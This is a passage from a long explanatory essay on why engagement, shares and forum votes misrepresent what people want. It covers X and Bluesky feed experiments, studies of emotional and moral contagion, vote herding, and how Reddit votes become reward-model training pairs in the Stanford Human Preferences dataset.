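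Overall, users wanted the algorithm's choices slightly more than the newest tweets, and reading them made users a little happier as well as angrier. So engagement carried some information about what people wanted. For political tweets, however, a feed that ignored users' behaviour and sorted by time would have served them better. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend longer on the platform with the engagement feed, so its managers had reason to think the algorithm was working.

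This is strong evidence that engagement and stated preference diverge on politics. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and the main results use the readers' own ratings. The results were similar when GPT-4 rated the tweets' content instead. The sample was younger than Twitter's users overall and more Democratic (56%, against 43% in a 2020 survey).

People who say they dislike angry politics may still only be giving the respectable answer. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports a relevant experiment. People were more likely to choose recommendations based on what they actually wanted than ones based on what they ideally wanted, and they enjoyed the former more. But recommendations based on their ideals left them feeling that their time was better spent, and made them more willing to pay for the service and use it again.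 However, people may say they would pay more than they actually would.

### What happens when stated preferences rank the feed

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by the user's own answers, scoring a tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and animosity than the engagement feed, and more happiness.

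Most of the political improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their out-group. The new feed had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the out-group as the engagement feed. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the feeds. People asked what they want can apparently choose content that agrees with them, so a chatbot developer who relied on such answers might end up rewarding sycophancy.

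This pattern may not hold for every kind of group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of Facebook, which defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group, while ranking by stated preference showed them less. Perhaps people see favouring their own race as a bias to resist but favouring their own party as a considered position.

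The researchers also tried breaking ties by choosing tweets without out-group animosity. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more of their own side. Each tweet could get only one of three answers, so ties were common and the tie-breaking rule had a lot of influence. The researchers' judgment about hostility, not the users', decided those ties. The experiment also had only about 20 tweets per user, half of them selected by engagement. A platform could search far more posts for civil ones from the other side.

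### Scoring users and posts on the same 19 values

Wanting to see a tweet is not the same as holding a value. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared users' values with the posts that X (formerly Twitter) chose for them. They used a scale by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges 19 basic values in a circle and divides them into four broad groups. Neighbouring values, such as caring and tolerance, have similar motives, while opposite ones, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

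In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported their own values in a survey and installed an extension that collected posts from the accounts they followed and from X's "For You" feed. A language model trained on human ratings scored the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated how those values affected a post's chance of getting from the followed accounts into the "For You" feed, an effect they call amplification. A positive number in the table means the algorithm favoured posts expressing that value.

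| Group of values | Examples | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | tradition, lawfulness, security | +0.133 |
| Openness to change | independent thought, novelty, pleasure | +0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, wealth, power | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | caring, tolerance, equality | −0.054 |

Epstein and colleagues compared these results with people's values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Participants' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with those the algorithm amplified. So people tended to follow accounts that shared their values, but when the algorithm chose among those accounts' posts, it slightly favored values they ranked lower. An effect this small can leave a feed that still broadly matches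 the user's values, because the algorithm starts with posts that do.

The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, whose average correlation was −0.23, compared with −0.04 for Republicans. In a second study by the same researchers, the correlations were −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so amplification was close to neutral for Republicans in both studies. Participants in both parties overestimated how well the algorithm matched their values.

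### When a reply counts for more than a like

Epstein and colleagues suspected that the algorithm had learned the mismatch from users' behaviour, so they recorded what participants did on X for a day. The table gives the correlation between participants' stated values and the values in the posts they responded to.

| Response | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
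| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values about as well as their choice of accounts did. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* summarises the study as showing that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That summary is too broad, because only Democrats' replies fit it.

Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, although replies made up only 6.8% of responses. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying angrily to a politician. If a like counts 1 and a reply 27, the photo scores 0.10 and the politician's post scores 0.27, so the politician's post ranks higher. If the user does reply, the algorithm counts the angry reply as interest and shows more such posts. A chatbot developer who counted long conversations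 as approval could make the same mistake with users who stay to argue.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers analysed only 961 responses from 149 people, which implies about 65 replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test with more data. The partisan gap may also have arisen because Democrats saw more posts to argue with. Likes, reposts and replies from X's users as a whole favoured posts that fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

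X has since changed its algorithm. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, confirmed in response to the study that the feed had once favoured replies and that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) reports Bier as saying that X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. His account supports the researchers' suspicion about replies. The change also means that their figures describe a feed that no longer exists, and it shows that a company can alter what engagement selects by changing the weight of a single signal.

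### Letting users set the values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a feed that ranks posts by Schwartz's values directly. The language model GPT-4o scores how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). The post's rank depends on the sum of each weight multiplied by the matching score:

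post score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and wealth −1. A post about a volunteer nurse that scores 5 on caring and 2 on achievement gets 5 + 1 = 6. A post boasting about a bonus that scores 4 on achievement and 6 on wealth gets 2 − 6 = −4, so it ranks lower.

This depends on the language model's labels, which the researchers checked against 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. The model's scores were 0.95 points from the average human rating, while individual raters were 1.07 points from the average of the others. This suggests the model is about as accurate as a typical rater, but people disagree so much about what a post expresses that any single label is rough.

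In one experiment, 141 X users filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. They then saw pairs of feeds, one ranked by a value they held strongly and the other by X, and identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In another, 250 users set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their own feed 73% of the time if they had changed one slider and 62% if they had changed more.

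Forty-seven of these users could adjust all 19 sliders, and they produced 188 feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the order of posts in each feed with X's order. Tau is the share of pairs of posts that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.06, so about 53% of pairs were in the same order and 47% were reversed, close to the even split expected from shuffling the posts.

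The result does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that current ranking algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see, because every post had already passed X's engagement filter. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who plays best, since teams have already turned away most short players. Similarly, X's selection of posts might have partly reflected users' values, even if the order within the feed did not. To find out, researchers would have to re-rank all the posts available to a user, including those that X left out.

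The content of X's feeds gives some independent support for the conclusion. Pleasure and novelty were the strongest values in the feeds, and values centred on the individual were much more prominent than those centred on other people. When users set the sliders, posts about caring, tolerance and equality gained the most. Epstein and colleagues found that X favours conservation values, but they measured which posts from followed accounts the algorithm promoted, whereas Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured the content of the whole feed, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

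People do not always want a feed that mirrors their values. The average correlation between users' questionnaire answers and their slider settings was only 0.39. Someone who cares most about family may open X for jokes. A mismatch between a feed and a person's values, of the kind Epstein and colleagues measured, is therefore weaker evidence of a bad feed than a user saying they don't want the posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested only whether people could recognise the feeds they had designed, not whether they would rather read them.

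### Most people leave no signal

The comparisons so far have been between people's behaviour and their own answers. A developer who adds up votes or comments across a platform has a further problem, because a small and unusual minority of users supplies most of them. Epstein and colleagues tracked 1,023 people as they viewed posts more than 31,000 times. The 961 likes, reposts and replies that the researchers could analyse came from 15% of those people.

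Posting is often even more concentrated. *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* found that the most active 1% of members wrote about 74% of posts, and the least active 90% wrote less than 2%.

Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, studied who stays silent. They recruited 520 Americans through Reddit advertisements, placed them in six private communities and gave them 20 political issues to discuss over four weeks. The 5,819 comments came from 331 of the participants. Those who followed the discussions without writing were more likely to find them toxic and disrespectful, but among those who did write, people who found the discussions toxic wrote more. Hostility seems to keep some people from commenting and lead others to comment more, and only the second group's views appear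 in the comments.

Paying participants $2 for each day they commented made contributions more equal, while reminders to be civil did not. A developer could also use payment to hear from quieter people, although the result would be more like a survey than a spontaneous signal.

Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, draw on data showing that 3.1% of active Reddit accounts posted a severely toxic comment within 18 months. Those accounts wrote a third of all comments on the site, toxic or not, or about 16 times as many per account, on average, as the rest. For the 3.1% figure, a comment counts as severely toxic only if nine in ten people would find it so. If five in ten are enough, the figure rises to a third of accounts.

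Lee and colleagues surveyed Americans, who estimated on average that about 41% of accounts were toxic, even after reading the strict definition. They also underestimated how many other Americans shared their wish for less harmful content. Participants who learned the true figures underestimated this less, so seeing a vocal minority probably distorts people's idea of what their group wants. This matters for preference data if voters or annotators try to judge what the community would approve of. *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* surveyed 511 Americans, who said that divisive posts spread widely but should not.

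*The Tip of the Iceberg* warns that researchers can misread public opinion in the same way. Suppose that 80 of a forum's 100 members want chatbots to be gentle and 20 want them to be blunt. Ten of those who want bluntness write nine comments each, and ten of those who want gentleness write one each. Counting comments would suggest that 90% of the forum wants bluntness. Counting each author once lowers the estimate to 50%, still far above the true 20%, because most of the members who want gentleness wrote nothing. Reweighting can correct for people who post too much, but finding out what the silent members think takes a survey or a panel.

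### A feed that turns down extreme users

A platform can also reduce the weight of its most extreme users. A team led by William Brady at Northwestern University tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. The team randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, according to the university's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another by time. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post a great deal, and more to constructive posts.

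The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. The third feed reduced toxic content and gave users a more accurate idea of what others found acceptable. After the election, its users also reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

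Because the researchers assigned the feeds at random, they could show that ranking caused these differences, which the audits of X could not do as directly. It is less clear which part of the third feed helped, because it both reduced the influence of prolific posters and made toxic posts less likely to appear. A fourth feed that reduced only the influence of prolific posters would separate the two effects. Making toxic posts less likely to appear also involves a top-down decision about content, although Brady, in Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, presents the design as a matter of representativeness that involves no such decision. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not carry over to other platforms.

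The engagement feed did not significantly change how much participants posted, liked or shared. A developer who examined only behaviour would therefore have missed the survey finding that users had a more distorted picture of one another.

### Survey answers and considered judgments

These audits compare engagement with survey answers given without briefing or discussion. They give good reason to distrust engagement, especially on politics, but cannot show that a deliberative panel would produce a better feed than a quick survey would.

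Participants in America in One Room felt more warmly towards the other party after a weekend of discussion in mixed groups. People who had deliberated might therefore ask for more posts from their political opponents, whereas participants in the study by Milli and colleagues wanted fewer. Ziv Epstein, who led the 2026 study of X, told 404 Media that a feed matching only people's own values would be "a very scary and dark reality". Epstein guessed that many people care about seeing diverse content, but admitted having no data on this.

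Stated preferences may depend partly on the feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no such political effects, so the shift in opinions may be specific to X.

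Researchers could test both possibilities by extending Milli and colleagues' design. They would ask users to rate tweets from their feeds, then assign some users to a chronological feed for several weeks and others to a balanced discussion of what feeds should show. Afterward, everyone would rate new tweets. If the ratings hardly changed, a developer could rely on the survey alone, which is cheaper.

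## Experiments on how emotion and other people's votes spread online

Feed algorithms distort the posts, shares and votes that a developer later counts, and so does people's influence on one another. Researchers use the word "contagion" for at least four kinds of influence. Readers may catch the mood of a post. They may share emotionally charged posts more often than calm ones, whatever they feel themselves. People whose angry posts get likes may learn to post angrily more often. Voters may copy the votes they can see. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others, and each distorts a count of opinions differently.

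### Catching a mood

The philosophical article *Emotions and Digital Well-Being* describes digital emotion contagion as a change in a reader's emotion that makes it more like the poster's. In the best-known test, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) altered the News Feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for a week in January 2012. Software classed a friend's post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. It hid some of the positive posts from one group of users and some of the negative posts from another. Depending on the user, each of these posts had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being hidden whenever the feed loaded. Two control groups had similar numbers of posts hidden at random.

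The table shows how the words in users' own posts changed compared with the controls, in percentage points of all the words they wrote. The effect size in brackets, d, is in standard deviations.

| Posts hidden | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 (0.02) | +0.04 (0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 (0.008) | −0.07 (0.02) |

Hiding positive posts therefore led people to write about one fewer positive word in every thousand. Even the largest effect in the table is a tenth of what usually counts as small. Kramer and colleagues argue that even a d of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. That could matter for public health, but it matters less to a developer who wants to know what share of people hold an opinion, because an effect this small would hardly change the proportions.

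The researchers also did not ask the users how they felt. A person whose friends are all posting bad news may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. The researchers argue that mimicry alone cannot explain why people wrote more positive words when they saw fewer negative posts, but tact could explain it. Users also wrote 3.3% fewer words when the software hid positive posts, so emotion in a feed may affect how much people write as well as their tone.

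Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used rain to study how emotion spreads on Facebook without manipulating anyone. Rain changes the emotional content of people's posts but cannot directly affect their friends in dry cities, so if the friends' posts also change, influence is a likely explanation. The researchers estimated that for each person rain affected directly, one or two others changed what they wrote. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, also worked without altering feeds, comparing what Twitter users had just read with what they posted next. Their evidence is weaker, because people who follow gloomy accounts may already be gloomy.

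The Facebook experiment is now better known for the objections to its ethics than for its results. Users had accepted the company's data policy when they joined, and the researchers counted this as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them worked, decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* recounts that critics objected to the lack of any further consent and of meaningful outside review. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma (2014), defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that Facebook and the lead researcher apologised.

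The same test would have caused no controversy if Facebook had kept the results to itself, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed consent in social media research* (2014). Similarly, if a chatbot company varies the warmth of its replies to see who keeps talking and doesn't publish the results, outsiders may never have a chance to object.

### Do moral and emotional words make messages spread?

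Someone can share an angry message without getting angry, so a separate line of research looks at what people pass on. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets on three political topics. They sorted words using two existing dictionaries, one of moral words and one of emotional words. "Duty" is only in the moral dictionary, "fear" is only in the emotional one, and "hate" is one of 159 words in both. They then estimated how each extra word of a given kind related to the number of retweets, controlling for the author's follower count and verified status and for any links or images in the tweet. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant result.

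| Topic | Tweets | Moral word | Emotional word | Moral-emotional word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 102,328 | −2% | 0% | +19%* |
| Same-sex marriage | 47,373 | −1% | +15%* | +17%* |
| Climate change | 413,611 | +4%* | +8%* | +24%* |

Each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with 20% more retweets on average. The effects multiply, so a tweet with two more such words would get 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as many retweets. Brady and colleagues called this "moral contagion".

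Whether positive or negative moral-emotional words went with more retweets depended on the topic, so a taste for anger doesn't fully explain the pattern. On climate change, negative words went with more retweets and positive ones made no clear difference. On same-sex marriage, where most tweets were celebratory, positive words went with many more retweets and negative ones with fewer. Sadness went with fewer retweets on all three topics.

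A common explanation for why moral-emotional messages spread, summarised in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, is that people share them to affirm their group's identity, that the messages attract attention, and that platforms reward both tendencies. This fits another 2017 finding that moral-emotional words in tweets about gun control and climate change increased retweets more among people on the author's political side than among their opponents.

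### The letters X, Y and Z

In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) reproduced these results from the original data, then applied the method to six other collections of political tweets, 380,471 tweets in total. For comparison, they tested a deliberately absurd theory that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The table shows the change in sharing for each extra moral-emotional word and for each extra X, Y or Z, before adding controls such as follower counts.

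| Collection | Moral-emotional word | X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | +15%* | +8%* |
| #MeToo | −9%* | +13%* |
| Mueller report | +28%* | +12%* |
| 2016 US election | +2% | +1%* |
| Brexit result | −11% | 0% |
| Women's March | +1% | −11%* |

Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of the six collections, while the letters did so in four. Only the COVID-19 and Mueller collections had the information needed to add the 2017 study's controls. With those controls, the Mueller effect held at 27%, but the COVID-19 effect fell to a statistically insignificant 1%. A count of the letters predicted sharing better than a count of moral-emotional words in five of the six collections. A fuller model that also counted purely moral and purely emotional words predicted sharing better than the letters did in four.

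Burton and colleagues also ran up to 40 defensible versions of the moral-word analysis on each of the three largest collections, varying the controls and sometimes dropping the most-shared tweets. The typical result was positive for COVID-19 and the Mueller report but slightly negative for #MeToo. The result for the letters was positive in all three collections.

The test by Burton and colleagues shows that this method can produce a statistically significant effect for the letter Y, which almost certainly doesn't cause people to retweet. One possible explanation is length, since a longer tweet has room for more of any letter and may also have more to say. Length could also affect the result for moral words, because longer tweets have room for more of them, and Burton and colleagues do not list length among the 2017 study's controls. Their test doesn't rule out moral contagion, which they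 say "may very well exist", since laboratory work seems to support it.

### The replication and later evidence

The main reply came from Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. In a preregistered repeat of the original analysis on 849,266 messages, each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more sharing. *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter* (Hendrix, 2021) lists the topics from an early version of the paper, which included Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court hearings, the death of George Floyd and pandemic masks. The researchers also combined all the available data, 4.8 million messages from 27 studies by five laboratories, and found an average effect of 12% (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). They found the effect again when they used a language model, GPT-3.5, instead of a dictionary to rate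 the messages.

This is good evidence that the association extends beyond the original three topics, and that 20% was too high. FORRT's *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records it as a success. But Burton and colleagues questioned both whether the result repeats and whether correlations in such data reflect causes, and the reply deals mainly with the first question. Neither combining 27 studies nor registering a plan in advance removes a confounding factor that most of the studies share. It would help to count the letters X, Y and Z in the same 27 datasets and see whether they also average 12%.

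*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found effects of 10% to 17% per word in posts by American news outlets on both Facebook and Twitter, but it used the same kind of correlational analysis, so it adds less evidence than it first appears to.

Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, reanalysed all nine collections of tweets from the 2017 and 2021 studies, using a language model to detect moral content. The effect of moral content on retweets was significant in seven, and in several of those, moral content went with more than three times as many retweets. These figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones because they are for moral content in general, after controlling for moral-emotional language. The paper's comparison column seems to mix the two, listing several of Burton and colleagues' figures for moral-emotional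 words beside the 2017 figures for purely moral words. The language model was only slightly more accurate than the dictionaries at recognising moral tweets (72%, against 68% to 70%). The project is still in progress.

*Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (2026) extends this research to video, examining TikTok and Instagram during the 2024 US election. It also describes an earlier experiment in which emotional moral framing strengthened people's moral convictions for at least two weeks. That experiment provides causal evidence about what people believe, but not about what they share.

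Political messages probably are shared more when they use moral-emotional language, by somewhat over 10% per word on average. The association varies a lot by topic, and it reversed for #MeToo. It is not yet known whether the words cause the sharing. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning calm or moral-emotional wording to otherwise identical messages.

### Two equal camps that look unequal

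Suppose that 1,000 people on a platform want chatbots to tell users when they are at fault, and another 1,000 want chatbots to stay out of it. Everyone writes one message. The first group uses three more moral-emotional words per message, and each extra word raises sharing by 20%, so its messages are shared 1.2³ ≈ 1.73 times as often. For every 1,000 shares the second group gets, the first gets about 1,730, or 63% of the total. If each share reaches the same number of people, the first group's messages also make up 63% of what people see.

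An analyst who counted shares as opinions would report a clear majority for candour when opinion was evenly split. By the same arithmetic, a side with only 37% of the members could appear to have half of them.

This takes the disputed 20% at face value. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates.

| Effect per word | Source | Relative sharing | Share of what people see |
|---|---|---|---|
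| 20% | 2017 average | 1.73 | 63% |
| 15% | Preregistered replication | 1.52 | 60% |
| 12% | Average of 27 studies | 1.40 | 58% |
| 6% | Low end of that average's interval | 1.19 | 54% |
| 0% | No effect | 1 | 50% |

Three extra words is also a lot for a short post. With one extra word and a 20% effect, the charged camp would make up 55%.

The analyst would be misled whether the words caused the extra sharing or only accompanied it, so the dispute over causes matters less here than it does for psychology. Whether the pattern holds between the two camps in question matters more, and #MeToo is a reason not to assume it does. Even if both camps used the same language, they might not benefit equally. PsyPost's *Moral emotional messages were especially contagious for conservatives in 2016* describes such a difference in political leaders' messages on social media. If people mostly share charged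 messages within their own camp, the other side may see few of the extra shares, but an analyst who adds up the totals will count them all.

### Learning that outrage earns likes

One camp might use more charged language because its members have learned that it gets more likes and shares. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used software trained to recognise outrage to analyse 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. When a user's outraged tweets got more likes and shares than usual, the user tended to express more outrage the next day, with an increase of 2% to 3% for a doubling of likes and shares.

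Infuriating news could produce both the likes and the next day's outrage, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 240 participants on a simulated version of Twitter. Participants chose which posts to share and learned to pick outraged ones when those earned more likes. They also adjusted to what others around them were posting. On the real Twitter, users in politically extreme networks responded less to feedback, perhaps because outrage was already normal there.

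The effect is small but could build up over years of posting, and it means an angry post partly reflects what an audience has rewarded. In *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) report that across 532,197 comments on online petitions, people who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous commenters. This is compatible with the effect of audience reward, and makes sense if the named commenters wanted credit for defending a norm. "Reward" here describes behaviour, and *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* calls the link between these findings and reward processing in the brain hypothetical.

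Readers then overestimate the anger. For *Overperception of Moral Outrage in Online Social Networks Inflates Beliefs About Intergroup Hostility* (2023), Brady and colleagues asked people who had just tweeted about politics how outraged they had felt. Other people read the tweets and systematically overestimated that outrage, especially if they often used social media to follow politics. Further experiments showed that overestimating individuals' outrage leads people to think the whole group is angrier and more hostile than it is. Some of the people who tweeted may have played down their anger once they had cooled off. Still, an annotator, a language model or anyone else inferring the strength of people's feelings from their posts could make the same mistake.

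Visible popularity can add to the outrage. PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics according to new study* describes experiments in which researchers varied the like and retweet counts on posts, and those that looked viral drew more outrage. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* suggests that a small group of condemners could grow as people who see the condemnation join in. This growth need not continue indefinitely. A 2025 paper by Daniel Effron and Brady proposes that hearing about the same misdeed repeatedly also dulls people's emotional response (abstract reprinted in Lewis (2025), *Normalizing*).

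### Copying visible votes

The strongest causal evidence concerns votes. For *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news site where users vote comments up or down, as on Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive one fake up-vote, one fake down-vote or neither. Comments with high early scores may simply be better, so random assignment was needed to separate the score's influence from the comment's quality.

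The next person to see a comment with a fake up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and these comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. Aral reports in *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that they were also 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, on a site where the average was 1.9. One early vote could therefore affect which comments became the most popular.

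Fake down-votes had no lasting effect on average. Some users followed them, but more users voted the comment up, apparently because they thought the low score was unfair. An up-vote may therefore express approval of a comment or only a belief that it deserves a higher score. Users also followed up-votes more readily on friends' comments, and up-voted friends' comments that had low scores.

MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that herding occurred for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT, general news or "fun". Questions about how an AI system should behave seem closer to politics and culture than to IT, although the experiment didn't test them. It also covered only one site, whose users already tended to vote up, and users of other sites might herd less.

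The fake votes drew more people into voting, so the researchers checked whether these votes had attracted more generous voters. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the researchers found little sign of this. The proportion of up-votes rose among the same groups of users, which he takes as evidence that opinions changed. It may show only that votes changed, because someone can vote with the crowd without thinking better of the comment.

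An earlier experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) shows how much copying can affect which songs become popular. More than 14,000 people could listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some were placed in one of eight groups and could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups, even though people were assigned to groups at random. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so quality still mattered, but a developer who saw only one group's download counts could not have told which hits were due to luck.

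Websites can reduce the problem. In 2013, Reddit began letting moderators hide comment scores for a set time after posting. But if the site still puts popular comments first, voters can guess the scores from the order.

### Anger as evidence

This doesn't mean that developers should filter out emotion. People get angry about things they value, and *WTF?! Covid-19, indignation, and the internet* argues that people who express indignation show others their moral commitments. If a widow writes in fury that a chatbot has been imitating her late husband, the developer learns about a harm that surveys may not have asked about. Her anger also shows how much the harm matters to her, which a rating of 2 out of 10 would not.

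Some political theorists have argued that deliberation itself distorts opinion by silencing people like her. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), Lynn Sanders objected that calls for calm, reasonable discussion favour those who already know how to sound that way, often the better educated and better off. Others may have equally good arguments but find that people dismiss them as emotional. Sanders proposed giving more room to testimony, in which people tell their own story without having to look for common ground. Iris Marion Young similarly argued that a preference for dispassionate speech reflects the habits of particular groups, and that democratic discussion should include rhetoric and storytelling. Young also defended activists who protest outside a meeting because others have already fixed its terms.

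This is a serious criticism of panels. Equal speaking time does not help much if participants feel they have to speak in a measured tone, and the deliberative polls on chatbots did not measure whether participants felt this way. Organisers could invite testimony from people harmed by chatbots and tell moderators not to treat anger as breaking the rules. Rawls's advice to set aside judgments made while upset also needs care, since someone may be upset because they have understood what happened.

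But Sanders and Young were worried about people who aren't heard at all, while amplification lets some people count more than once. The widow's message may give everyone who reads it a good reason to change their mind, but if three words raise the number of people who share it from 1,000 to 1,730, the developer has not learned that more people agree with her.

Shares are a poor measure of how strongly people feel. A defender of online signals might use the extra shares this way, on the reasonable principle that a minority who care deeply should sometimes prevail over an indifferent majority. But shares depend on the feelings and habits of the people who pass a message on as well as on the author's, and authors adjust their tone to what earned likes before. A developer who wants to know how strongly people feel can ask each of them once, and ask why. In the example, that would reveal two camps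 of equal size, and it might also show that the camp using charged language cares no more than the other.

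## Preference datasets built from votes, verdicts and thumbs

Forum votes usually reach an AI system as preference pairs. Researchers take two comments on the same post, treat the one with the higher score as the preferred reply, and train a reward model on the result. They have done this with millions of pairs. The voters were not comparing those two comments and did not know their votes would be used for training.

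### From two comments to one pair

Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from baking to legal advice. It has 385,563 pairs of replies. In Stanford's accompanying description, last updated in March 2023, they say they picked large forums where people ask questions and readers value helpful answers. Each record holds a post, two direct replies to it, and the replies' scores and posting times. A reply's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one.

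A higher score is not enough to make a comment the preferred one, because early comments are visible for longer and so collect more votes. The researchers keep a pair only when the higher-scoring comment is also the later one. (One line of the description reverses this rule, but that contradicts both its opening explanation and its definition of the field that stores the time difference.)

Suppose that a cook asks why her hollandaise keeps splitting and gets three answers.

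| Answer | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Your pan is too hot." | 9:00 | 12 |
| B: the same advice, with a way to rescue the sauce | 11:00 | 30 |
| C: "Buy it in a jar." | 8:00 | 45 |

B came two hours after A and still scored higher, so the dataset would record B as preferred to A, with a time difference of 7,200 seconds and a score ratio of 2.5. C has the highest score, but it came first and may owe its lead to exposure. The rule therefore discards its pairs with A and B, which leaves C out of the data.

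A reward model trained on the remaining pair learns to score B above A, using the Bradley-Terry formula. That formula describes people choosing between two options, but nobody here chose between A and B. Some readers may have upvoted both answers, and A's voters may have left before B appeared. B's author may also have read A and improved on it. The totals also hide disagreement, since a score of 30 could mean 29 upvotes and no downvotes, or 129 upvotes and 100 downvotes. *VPO* (2024) uses the two scores to set a target probability for each pair, so that a narrow lead counts for less than a wide one. This is an improvement, but the scores of 30 and 12 still don't come from a direct comparison of the two answers.

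The researchers kept only unedited text posts from before 2023 with a score of at least 10, and left out adult content. Comments needed a score of at least 2 and could not come from moderators, deleted accounts or the person who had asked the question. As a result, the data contain few answers that readers thought were very bad. The researchers took at most 50 comments per post, which still allows one post to supply up to 1,225 pairs. They advise anyone training a model to consider a lower limit.

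A model trained on 95% of the posts in each forum picked the comment voters preferred in 72% to 73% of pairs from the remaining 5%, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy in individual forums ranged from 65% to 80%. Votes therefore follow patterns that a model can learn, but this result does not show whether those patterns reflect helpfulness, length or a confident tone.

### What its creators warn about

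The dataset's creators acknowledge several weaknesses. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. The preferred answer is not necessarily the more factual one, and most comments cite no sources. The labels measure helpfulness, so they are unsuitable for teaching a model to avoid harm.

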